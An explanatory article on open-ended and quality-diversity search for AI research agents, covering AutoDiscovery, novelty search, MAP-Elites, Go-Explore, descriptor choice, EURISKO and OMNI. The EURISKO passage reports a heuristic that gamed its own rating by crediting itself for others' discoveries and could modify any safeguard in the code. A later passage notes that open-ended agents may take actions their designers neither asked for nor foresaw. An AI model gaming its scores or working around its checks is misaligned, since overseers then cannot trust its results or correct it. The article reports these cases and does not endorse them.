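# Open-ended and quality-diversity search over research directions

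## What is an open-ended search over research directions?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and reports results with little human help. Most research agents work on a problem that a person gives them. Some are given no problem and look for research directions, meaning questions or lines of work they could pursue. An open-ended search over research directions aims to keep producing new and learnable things, with no final target. The methods come from open-endedness research, a field with roots in artificial life, where researchers wanted programs to keep inventing as biological evolution does.

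AutoDiscovery, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a simple example. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), a user uploads a dataset, adds some context and decides how many experiments to pay for, but does not have to supply a question. The agent can then run unattended. Oncologists at the Swedish Cancer Institute tried it on a dataset of breast cancer mutations. The agent started with broad patterns in which mutations occur together and narrowed these to the hypothesis that patients with a mutated PIK3CA gene have fewer TP53 mutations than expected by chance. Nobody had to name these two genes beforehand. The agent's language model estimated the probability of the hypothesis at 0.50 on average before the analysis and 0.82 afterwards. The agent counted this increase as a surprise and went on to related hypotheses. If the pattern is real, the two mutations may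 benefit a tumour in the same way, or cells with both may die.

Sometimes the user does have a question and the agent finds something else. The economist Sanchaita Hazra had collected data on how academics edit abstracts, to compare human-written and AI-written texts. According to Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery* (2026), the agent found that authors with doctorates edited AI-written abstracts much more heavily than authors with lower degrees, an effect Hazra had not been looking for. Hazra later confirmed it independently. Ai2 chose both stories to present its own tool, so they illustrate how such a search works but not how often it succeeds.

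### The loop of a research agent

Nearly all research agents run a version of the same loop. The agent proposes a hypothesis or an experiment and tests it, usually by writing and running code. An evaluator, which can be a program, a model or a person, scores the result. The agent adds the result to an archive of earlier finds and uses the archive as the starting point for its next proposal. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reserves the term "closed-loop" for systems in which results feed back into the next step, which excludes systems that go once from idea to finished report.

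An agent with a question and an agent without one can share all of this machinery. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, the paper behind Ai2's tool, call the usual arrangement goal-driven: the user provides a research question, and the agent generates hypotheses that bear on it. In the open-ended arrangement the agent generates hypotheses by its own measure of promise and uses the results to propose more, in "a never-ending process". (In practice the process ends when the budget does. Their experiments allowed 500 hypotheses per dataset, which is also the cap in Ai2's hosted version.)

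A fixed objective is a goal or score that somebody sets before the search starts and leaves unchanged during it, so the evaluator can measure how close each result comes. An open-ended search has no such target, so an interestingness judge determines which leads deserve more work. The judge is a model or formula that rates whether a candidate is worth pursuing. AutoDiscovery uses a formula for how far the evidence moved the language model's beliefs. This formula is also a score fixed in advance, but it leaves the subject open because it can rate a finding about any pair of genes, and no particular finding would complete the search.

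The archive matters because each discovery can change where the search looks next. HypAgent, the system in *Searching for What Matters* (2026), receives a large table and one outcome to explain, such as whether customers of an online shop make a purchase. Purchases might depend on a discount threshold, delivery time and a marketing campaign that works for only one group of customers. An agent that only looks for strong effects will find the strongest one and then keep finding variations of it. HypAgent therefore models the part of the outcome that an accepted hypothesis explains, subtracts it and searches in what remains.

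### Who chooses the problem

People use "autonomous" for agents with very different amounts of freedom, and it helps to sort them by what the human has already decided.

A human can set the problem and leave the method to the agent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) ranks scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. This arrangement is roughly level 3, at which the system selects and runs experiments within a predefined question. For example, Eve, a laboratory robot for early drug discovery, selected its own experiments, but people had configured the screening assays and fixed the targets.

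A human can also set only the field and let the agent pick the problem, which is close to King's level 4. AutoDiscovery roughly fits this description, because a user who uploads a table of cancer mutations has chosen a field. The agents in *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgment, also fit, because they receive only one paper as inspiration and the instruction "Choose your own questions and methods."

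At level 5 the agent picks both field and problem. King judges that no existing system has the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and that present systems usually work in domains that humans chose. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on the development of a language model, also draws the line between high and full autonomy where the AI starts to identify research objectives itself. The report rates each kind of task in AI development separately, and none reaches the top level. Running experiments comes close, but designing model architectures and learning algorithms is rated well below it.

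Some systems fall between these degrees. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a simulated scientific community in which humans provide a main question, such as whether a game-playing network forms internal plans. The agents, typically six, choose their own directions under that question and read one another's papers.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) offers some evidence of how instructions affect an agent's choice of research topic, based on 13 development runs of one system. When the instructions named no field, the agent listed two candidate questions, chose a calculation about a variant of the birthday problem (how likely it is that two people in a group share a birthday) and finished in about 12 minutes of a three-hour limit. With computer science as the field, most later runs chose topics such as caches,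 document retrieval and tools for coding agents. In one of them, 7 of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication, which resembled the constraints that the instructions placed on the run itself. Fujimura then deleted the field and added a one-sentence hint about societal problems and open data. Of the next 15 candidates, 14 concerned societal problems.

Fujimura thinks the hint gave the agent a different area rather than more freedom. The model was the same as in the two previous runs, but other instructions changed along with the hint, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, the runs suggest that an agent that isn't given a field takes its direction from whatever else is in its context.

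Fujimura also considers separately who selects the results to show. The developers of The AI Scientist-v2, an agent that writes machine-learning papers, picked the most promising output themselves before submitting it to a workshop. An agent that chooses its own problem may still rely on people to select its best result.

People still make most of these choices. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (November 2026) assumes that humans normally choose the problems. Of the 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 21 involve a human at one or more points in the process.

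### A definition of open-endedness

So far "open-ended" has meant that nobody supplies the question. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts (papers, designs, programs), and an observer tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, the error in predicting artifact T after seeing only the first t, and let E[…] be the average over the system's randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

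Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment t, and some artifact further on will always be harder to predict than the one at hand.

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Keep the artifact the same and let the observer see more of the history, and the prediction improves.

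Hughes and colleagues use television noise to show why neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. Suppose, for example, that every pixel is black or white with equal chance and that the observer starts out expecting 70 per cent black. Under logarithmic loss, the observer's average error is about 1.13 bits per pixel. Watching the noise teaches the observer the true odds, and the error falls towards 1 bit, the lowest possible average, so the noise is learnable. But every frame comes from the same odds, so an observer that has stopped learning finds a frame next year no harder to predict than the next frame, and novelty fails. Now suppose that somebody keeps switching to a random channel with arbitrary new odds. The viewer may keep being surprised, but past channels give no information about the next one, so a longer history does not improve predictions, and learnability fails.

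A research laboratory can meet both conditions for an observer such as a physics student at another laboratory. If the student knows only Newtonian mechanics, Maxwell's equations are hard to predict and quantum mechanics is even harder. But each paper the student reads makes the later ones easier to predict.

Interestingness enters the definition through the loss rather than as a separate term, because the observer decides which features of an artifact are worth predicting. The student, for example, will study a new method closely and may ignore the font. So a system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but they require the observer to fix the loss without knowing the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent others and call the system open-ended based on those.

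Few real systems could meet the conditions indefinitely, so Hughes and colleagues also allow for finite open-endedness, up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned from a huge pool of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, as it reached the limits of the task pool and its network.

By this standard, an agent that starts without a question is not automatically open-ended. A single table of mutations probably holds a limited number of patterns that an oncologist would care about, and once the oncologist has learned them, the agent's findings stop being novel. Other authors use the word more loosely. For Du and Chung, an open-ended task is one with no well-defined measure of progress, and in *Searching for What Matters* the word means only that nobody has specified what to discover. A claim about "open-ended"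 agents in one paper may therefore not apply to those in another.

### How quality-diversity search differs

Many techniques in this area come from quality-diversity search, which looks for many different solutions, each good of its kind. In *Quality Diversity* (2016), Pugh, Soros and Stanley took the idea from natural evolution, which improves organisms within each niche while spreading into new ones. Quality-diversity search is easy to confuse with open-ended search, and the formal statement shows the difference.

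*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) starts from two functions. The function f(x) measures how well a solution x performs, and the descriptor b(x) gives the features by which the search compares solutions. For each kind of solution k, the search looks for the x with the highest f(x) among those whose descriptor b(x) equals b(k). For a walking robot, f might be the distance covered and b the share of time that each foot touches the ground. The search then returns a collection of gaits, each the best of its type.

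Here the programmer chooses both f and b in advance. *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (2023) describes the aim as good and varied solutions to "a predefined task". Quality-diversity search can therefore serve a fixed objective. For example, a research agent could collect many ways to raise the score on one benchmark, sorted by method, and nothing in the procedure would lead it to ask whether the benchmark was worth pursuing. The choice of descriptor also limits the search. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?* (2023) warns that a collection can be very diverse by one descriptor but have little diversity by another that somebody might care about.

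Novelty search has no fixed objective because it rewards only difference from what it has already found, but MAP-Elites does have one, since it keeps the best performer in each cell of its archive. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, however, describe quality-diversity methods as searching without a fixed objective.

According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), quality-diversity search collects varied solutions, while open-ended variants also generate new challenges. POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated agents that must cross them, combines the two ideas. It applies a quality-diversity algorithm to the courses, so that new problems keep appearing as the agents improve. Hughes and colleagues expect even POET to level off once its agents can solve every terrain it can represent.

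Sheth and colleagues adopt the definition by Hughes and colleagues and build a safety argument on it, warning about unpredictable behaviour and searches that may continue without limit. For research agents, these warnings imply that an open-ended search has no natural stopping point and ends only when somebody imposes a stopping rule. They also imply that such a search leads agents to take more actions that their designers neither asked for nor foresaw when they set the agents' permissions.

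## How does a search for novelty work without a target?

Both safety claims concern searches that have no target. The argument for removing the target comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects some as parents, makes randomly altered copies of them, and repeats. The program usually selects the candidates that score closest to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that selecting by this score can lead a search into a dead end, because the intermediate steps needed to reach the goal often leave the score unchanged or even lower it.

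Lehman and Stanley use the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around two fingers when the wearer pulls them apart, as an example of a deceptive problem. To get out, the wearer first has to push the fingers together, and a search that rewarded only outward movement would reject that push every time. They call such useful intermediate steps stepping stones. They expect more ambitious goals to be more deceptive, because the stepping stones are harder to recognise in advance. But they define deception loosely, as a reasonable evolutionary algorithm failing to reach the goal in a reasonable time, so the claim that ambitious goals are deceptive is partly true by definition.

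In the book chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) add evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like and building on one another's results. Users have evolved faces, cars and butterflies this way. Most of these pictures had close ancestors that looked like something else and that people had kept for other reasons. Users who set out to evolve a particular kind of image often failed. When researchers made a finished Picbreeder image the target, the site's own algorithm could not effectively evolve it again. Because people chose the pictures at every step, this evidence supports searching without a shared goal but does not show that a program can do so without human taste.

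### The maze experiment

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley tested the argument on a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steers the robot, using the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. Some corridors lead close to the goal and then end. In the harder of two mazes, the route to the goal passes through places that score much worse than these dead ends.

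The networks came from NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with very small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Lehman and Stanley ran it with three methods of scoring the robots and kept all other settings the same. Objective-driven search rewarded a robot for finishing near the goal. Novelty search rewarded it for finishing far from where other robots had finished. The third method gave each robot a random score. A run succeeded when some robot finished within five units of the goal, so novelty search used the goal to detect success but never to choose parents.

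| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-driven search | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the medium maze, objective-driven search took 56,334 evaluations on average, about three times as many as novelty search. On the hard maze, objective-driven search did no better than random scoring. Its robots clustered in the dead ends, while novelty search's robots finished all over the maze.

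Novelty search lost nearly all of this advantage when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls. A robot could then leave the maze and stop anywhere outside, earning a reward for each new stopping place without any skill at getting through the maze. In the closed maze, the walls had helped direct the search, because robots soon had to learn to get around them to finish somewhere new. Rewarding closeness to the goal did not help in the open maze either. It succeeded 2 times in 100, compared with 5 for novelty search, and the difference is not statistically significant. As a substitute for walls, Lehman and Stanley suggest a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate must meet before its novelty counts.

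Research directions probably resemble the open maze more than the closed one, because an agent can always change a question in a way that is new but teaches nobody anything.

Lehman and Stanley deliberately built dead ends into the hard maze, so the result does not show how common such problems are. The book chapter has a fairer test, which ran each method ten times on each of 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than objective-driven search or random selection did. However, it succeeded less often as the mazes became more complex, and few mazes with a shortest path above 80 squares were solved reliably by any method. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar decline. With the best setting for each maze, novelty search succeeded in 48 runs on the original hard maze, 39 on a harder one and 24 on the hardest.

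Novelty search has also outperformed objective-driven search outside mazes. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, walkers evolved with novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for objective-driven search. Lehman and Stanley still warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better", and describe it as one more tool.

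The fault may also lie in a particular score rather than in having a goal. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) keeps the objective in its mazes but splits it into parts, such as the reward a robot collects in each quadrant. It uses lexicase selection, which compares candidates on one part at a time, in random order, without adding the parts up. Performance rose with the number of parts, and with 16 or 64 of them the method outperformed MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity algorithm described below. However, because the parts correspond to areas of the maze, the method uses information about where a robot has been. Novelty search also uses this information, but a single distance to the goal leaves it out.

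### The novelty search algorithm

Novelty search changes only the score in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Each round has five steps:

1. Run every candidate and record its descriptor, which in the maze is the robot's final position.
2. Find the candidate's k nearest neighbours by descriptor, among both the archive and the current population.
3. Take the mean distance to those neighbours as the novelty score.
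4. If the score is above a threshold, ρ_min, add the candidate to the archive permanently.
5. Select the candidates with the highest scores as parents, make altered copies of them and start again.

Written as a formula, the novelty score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbour, μ₂ the second nearest and so on, and dist is the distance between two descriptors. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and used squared distances in the maze.

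A smaller example uses k = 2 and ordinary distances. Its descriptor places research directions on a plane, with topic as the first coordinate and method as the second. The archive holds four directions, at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (5,5). The example leaves out the current population to keep the arithmetic short.

A candidate at (0.5,0.5) lies 0.71 from each of the first three directions, so its novelty score is 0.71. A candidate at (4,1) lies 3.16 from (1,0) and 4 from (0,1), its two nearest neighbours, so its score is 3.58. If the threshold is 3, only the second candidate enters the archive.

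The new entry lowers the score of everything near it. A third candidate at (4,2) would have scored 3.38 before the entry was added, enough to qualify. With the new entry as a neighbour at distance 1, it scores only 2.08 and stays out. Candidates similar to what the search has just found now score lower, so over time the search tends to spread across the whole range of descriptors.

Novelty search uses a formula fixed in advance, as AutoDiscovery does for surprise, but Lehman and Stanley's book chapter distinguishes novelty from an objective in the usual sense, which describes an area that the search should move towards. Novelty favours no area permanently, because it depends on what the search has already found. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) makes the same distinction between novelty search and optimisation with a fixed objective.

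Without an archive, a population could move from one region to another and then back to the first, collecting rewards for novelty each time. Some designs add the most novel candidates to the archive, and others add candidates at random (*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, 2020). The archive may not have to be large. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. But a maze with two-dimensional descriptors is an easy case. *BR-NS* (2021) reproduced the basic maze result and warns that too small an archive can cause cycling in higher-dimensional spaces.

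Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search can succeed without trying every possible network, though the number of them is practically unlimited. First, many different networks produce the same behaviour, and the search doesn't reward a new network for repeating an old behaviour. Second, NEAT starts with small networks, so simple behaviours tend to come first. A two-legged robot, for example, can earn rewards by falling over in new ways, but once it has used up the easy ways to fall, it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new. The second reason depends on NEAT, and it need not hold for a research agent whose language model can propose a complicated idea at the start.

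### MAP-Elites keeps the best of each kind

Novelty search scores a bad solution as highly as a good one if both are equally unusual. Colas, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* that when the space of behaviours is large, novelty search can keep producing new outcomes, few of which matter for any task. One remedy is to select on a weighted sum of novelty and performance. MAP-Elites instead keeps novelty and performance separate.

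Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced the MAP-Elites algorithm in detail. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest, then divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid of cells. MAP-Elites fills some cells with random solutions. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the solution there, measures the copy's performance and features, and finds the cell that matches those features. It stores the copy in that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the current solution, which it replaces.

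Suppose a research agent collects directions about why language models make mistakes in arithmetic. It sorts them by suspected cause and by purpose, and an evaluator scores each direction from 0 to 10 after a trial experiment. The grid might look like this:

| Suspected cause | Explain the mistakes | Reduce the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6 | 7 |
| Network design | 3 | empty |
| Wording of the question | 5 | 4 |

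The agent now proposes a second way of reducing mistakes through better training data, and it scores 6. The agent discards it because that cell already holds a 7, even though 6 is higher than most scores in the grid. The agent then proposes a new network design meant to reduce mistakes, which scores only 2 but is kept because its cell is empty. Finally, an explanation based on network design scores 5 and replaces the 3 in its cell.

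Keeping the 2 lets this weak design serve as a parent. An altered copy may improve on it, or may belong in another cell and become the best design there. Mouret and Clune saw this when they traced the ancestors of four solutions in one experiment. Most parents came from nearby parts of the grid, but the full lines of descent often passed through many different regions.

In that experiment, neural networks had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both sides of an eight-pixel image. A 512 × 512 grid sorted the networks by connection cost and by how modular they were. Mouret and Clune ran MAP-Elites and three alternatives 20 times each, with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites filled more cells than the alternatives, and its best networks outperformed those found by an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. They called these data preliminary, but the result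 fits the argument about stepping stones. MAP-Elites still selected for performance, but it escaped the dead ends by comparing networks only within the same cell.

The grid makes MAP-Elites easier to predict than novelty search, because a candidate competes only with the occupant of its own cell. It also limits which differences the search can record. A direction that tests a cause of arithmetic mistakes other than the three listed has no cell, so the agent has to put it in one that doesn't fit or leave it out.

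Current research agents use this method in several forms. *FML-bench* (2026), a comparison of such agents, describes OpenEvolve, which keeps MAP-Elites archives of programs on a grid whose two axes describe the code's behaviour. *Praxist* (2026) applies the method to research planning, as in the example above. Each cell combines the family of mechanism under study, the part of the system that the experiment changes, and the experiment's intent. Limits on each of these keep the agents from all working in one direction that looks promising. The limits are strict in the first round and become recommendations later.

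*AgentDiscover* (2026) gives its agents a searchable record of past work and lets them decide how to search it. Some of the more than 2,500 queries they wrote retrieved the best candidate for each idea, which is the MAP-Elites rule with ideas as cells. The most common type of query listed how often the agents had tried each idea and the best score it had reached. Sorting this list by fewest attempts shows which directions have been neglected. The underlying language models were presumably trained on text about quality-diversity search, so these queries are weak evidence that agents would arrive at the rule on their own.

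### Go-Explore returns before it explores

MAP-Elites makes an altered copy of an old solution and runs it from the beginning. This works badly when the interesting part starts only after a long series of precise actions. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player may need hundreds of such actions between rewards. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) introduced an algorithm for such problems.

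The usual approach at the time was to give an agent a bonus for reaching places it had seldom visited. Ecoffet and colleagues identify two ways this can fail. The first is detachment. Suppose the agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then happens to wander into the eastern one and explores it completely. It has already collected the bonuses on the path back to the unexplored half of the western maze, so it has little incentive to return, and its network may have forgotten the route. The second, derailment, happens when the agent does try to return, but the random actions it needs for exploration take it off the route.

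Go-Explore keeps an archive of states it has reached. It chooses a state from the archive, favoring those that it has rarely visited or that recently led to something new. It returns to that state without exploring along the way, usually by reloading a saved simulator state, and only then takes random actions. It groups similar states into cells. When it reaches a new cell, it stores the state and the route to it. If the cell already exists, the new route replaces the old one only if it is better, for instance because it is shorter or scores more points.

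Go-Explore still uses the game's score, but it keeps low-scoring cells as possible starting points. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the method to lighting a house room by room, and older methods to searching it with a flashlight. On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points without any knowledge specific to the game, while the best earlier methods averaged about 11,500. The Go-Explore average includes a second phase, in which a neural network learns from the stored routes to play reliably when the game adds random disturbances.

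A later paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and received no reward until it succeeded. A standard learning algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames of training. Adding a bonus for rarely visited cells did not help, even though this method used the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, including two behind latched doors, and the networks trained on its routes succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. Since both methods defined novelty in the same way, the comparison suggests that Go-Explore succeeded because it could return to cells it had already visited.

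A research agent can easily return to an abandoned line of work when the work consists of software, because it can save the code, data and trained model and reload them weeks later. It cannot restore a laboratory experiment that has used up a tissue sample in this way.

### The descriptor decides what counts as different

Novelty search, MAP-Elites and Go-Explore all depend on someone deciding which differences matter. In the example with four archived directions, the candidate at (4,1) scored 3.58 and the one at (0.5,0.5) scored 0.71. If the descriptor recorded only the method, which is the second coordinate, both candidates would score 0.5 against the same archive, because the unfamiliar topic of the candidate at (4,1) would no longer count.

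Lehman and Stanley tried several descriptors in the hard maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times per run, for a descriptor with 400 dimensions, did no significant harm. With a very coarse descriptor, a four-by-four grid that distinguished only 16 final positions, the search took about three times as long as usual but still solved the maze. The search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs when the descriptor was the robot's distance from the goal, which treats a robot in a dead end as identical to one at the same distance in a quite different part of the maze. Lehman and Stanley conclude that the amount of detail matters less than whether the descriptor hides the stepping stones.

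Detail can still hurt when it is irrelevant to the task. When *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022) replaced a chosen feature, such as position in a maze, with the entire final state of the system, two novelty-based methods covered less of the space that mattered for the task. In Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues first formed cells by shrinking each game frame to a grey image of 11 × 8 pixels. When they used the player's position, room, level and keys instead, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose from 43,763 to 666,474.

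Such results support the objection that the designer removes the goal from the score and puts it back through the descriptor. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that because a person supplies the descriptor, the exploration, diversity and final reward all depend on that person's beliefs. The maze experiment is open to this criticism. Its task was to reach a location, so Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final location as the descriptor. Somebody who did not know the task might have chosen average speed, and the search could then have filled its archive with fast and slow robots that never left the first corridor. In *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) found that the performance of quality-diversity algorithms depends on how closely the descriptor aligns with the measure of quality.

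One reply is that a descriptor selects which dimensions to measure, but not which direction along them to prefer. In the maze, both novelty search and objective-driven search calculated their scores from the robot's final position alone. Novelty search gave no extra credit for being near the goal, and it solved the hard maze in 39 runs, while objective-driven search solved it in 3. The descriptor reflected knowledge of the task but did not give novelty search a destination. This answers the charge that the descriptor is an objective in disguise, but not the charge of bias, since a search will tend to miss whatever its descriptor leaves out.

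Another approach is to let the program learn the descriptor. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) notes that researchers nearly always chose descriptors by hand for each task, and proposes deriving them from the data without human labels. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) presents a method that also learns the space in which it measures novelty. With a learned descriptor, researchers don't need to know beforehand which features matter, but somebody still decides what data the program learns from, and the descriptor can pick up unimportant differences.

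Choosing a distance measure is harder for research directions than for a maze. Two directions can share a topic and a method but differ in whether anyone would care about the answer, and a distance based on topic and method misses that difference. Some designers therefore add a language model to judge how interesting each direction is.

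## How can a program judge what is interesting?

A novelty score measures how much an experiment differs from earlier ones, and such differences are easy to produce. A research agent could test whether a language model adds 20-digit numbers less accurately than 19-digit ones, then try 21 digits, then repeat the series with multiplication. If the descriptor records the operation and the length of the numbers, every one of these experiments counts as new. When the archive fills up around 20 digits, the agent can keep getting high novelty scores by moving on to 200-digit numbers.

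Agarwal and colleagues met this problem when they wrote a program that searched tables for patterns without using a language model. It ran standard statistical tests on up to a million subsets of the data in under ten minutes. Many of its findings were mathematically distinct but repeated the same general pattern in different subsets. After a language model merged the duplicates, an average of 109 distinct surprising findings remained. A program that looks for research directions therefore needs a way to reject most of the new directions it finds.

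### Hand-written rules: AM and EURISKO

One approach is to write down what makes an idea promising. Lenat's program AM (1976) started with 115 simple concepts from set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, but no problem to solve. It kept an agenda of possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, with the reasons for doing each one, and repeatedly carried out the task with the best reasons. It discarded uninteresting results and attached mildly interesting ones to an existing concept. A very interesting result became a new concept, whose blank entries added tasks to the agenda.

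Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* distinguishes heuristics that guided AM towards promising topics from those that rated its finds for usefulness and "interestingness". One heuristic was that if ten times as many things failed a test as passed it, a weaker version of the test might be more interesting. AM found very few examples of equal sets, so it weakened the test of equality to "has the same length as", a first step towards the idea of number. Another heuristic was to look at the extreme cases of a function. When AM applied this to the divisors of a number, it found the primes, which have the fewest, and numbers with unusually many.

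AM conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. But it found no mathematics on its own that was new to humanity, and its progress slowed. Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), gives a reason for the slowdown that has little to do with judging interest. AM stored each concept as a short program in LISP, a language closely related to mathematics, so small changes to the code often produced other meaningful concepts. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, such changes rarely produced anything useful, and AM could not write new heuristics to guide them.

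Lenat built EURISKO to find new heuristics as well as new concepts. Each heuristic and concept had a rating called Worth, from 0 to 1000, which EURISKO adjusted according to how useful it had been. One concept's rating fell from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent time looking for analogies to it and found little. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting. Lenat reports that human inspection later confirmed this judgement.

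The ratings could also go badly wrong. One of the first heuristics EURISKO created reached a rating of 999, and Lenat could not see at first what made it so good. Whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture with a high rating, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for other heuristics' finds. This is an early case of reward hacking, which means obtaining a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure (researchers have recorded many others since). Lenat found it hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not change it.

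EURISKO did best when an outside test, rather than its own ratings, decided what worked. Lenat had it design fleets for a space-war game with over a hundred pages of rules, and it tested the designs in simulated battles. Its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Lenat describes its discoveries as loopholes in the rules rather than insights into naval warfare. For instance, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

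Lenat also supplied some of the judgement himself. About every 12 hours of running time, he deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited about 60 per cent of the tournament victory to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO.

### Learning progress

Another approach scores tasks by the agent's learning progress rather than by their subject matter. Learning progress is the recent change in how often the agent succeeds at a task. Tasks that the agent always fails or always completes score zero, so it practises the ones it sometimes completes.

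*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure of learning progress adapted from work by Kanitscheider and colleagues. The method keeps a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success rate on each task. If the fast average is 0.30 and the slow one 0.10, the agent has recently improved, and the gap of 0.20 is its raw learning progress. The method ignores the sign of the gap, so an agent also returns to tasks that it is forgetting. It gives extra weight to changes at low success rates, because a hard task offers few successes to learn from. *OMNI* also adjusts for how often an agent succeeds by acting at random, so that chance successes are not counted as skill.

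A learning-progress score soon returns to zero on random noise such as television static, because the agent's predictions stop improving. A reward for large prediction errors would keep the agent watching the static.

But a task can be learnable and still pointless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement takes some learning, so learning progress never rules out the next one. Learning progress is also hard to apply to research directions, because measuring it requires repeated attempts at the same task. Once an agent has established whether two mutations occur together, it has no success rate to improve on that question.

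### OMNI asks what people would find interesting

Zhang and colleagues argue that any formula for interestingness will fail once a search optimises it, because the search will find things that score well without being interesting. They instead ask a language model. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on this writing should have picked up some of their taste.

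OMNI uses both learning progress and a language model to choose which task an agent practises next. It first gives each task a sampling weight based on the agent's progress on it. It then gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and has it predict which of the others people would find interesting. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's weight by 0.001, so the agent hardly ever practises it.

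Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, keys and doors where an agent follows written instructions. In Crafter, they chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that only changed a number, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. BabyAI had 1,364 tasks. The language model was GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in BabyAI. They compared their method with two baselines, one that chose tasks at random and one that used learning progress alone. Each method ran ten times in each world, and a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time.

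| Median number of tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, all tasks (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Much of the gain in Crafter came from learning progress, which steered the agent away from the 1,023 impossible tasks. The language model added to this gain, even on tasks it did not favour. Agents trained with OMNI learned more of the boring tasks than agents trained on learning progress alone, presumably because an agent that can reliably collect wood can also complete a boring task such as collecting it seven times.

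Zhang and colleagues then replaced the language model with an oracle that always gave the intended answer, and performance hardly changed, so the model had separated interesting tasks from boring ones almost perfectly. This was easy, however, because they had created the boring tasks by repeating the interesting ones and, in two further tests, by joining two tasks together or rewording them. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise trivial variations, which are the main weakness of novelty search, but not that it can tell which of two reasonable research questions is worth a month of work.

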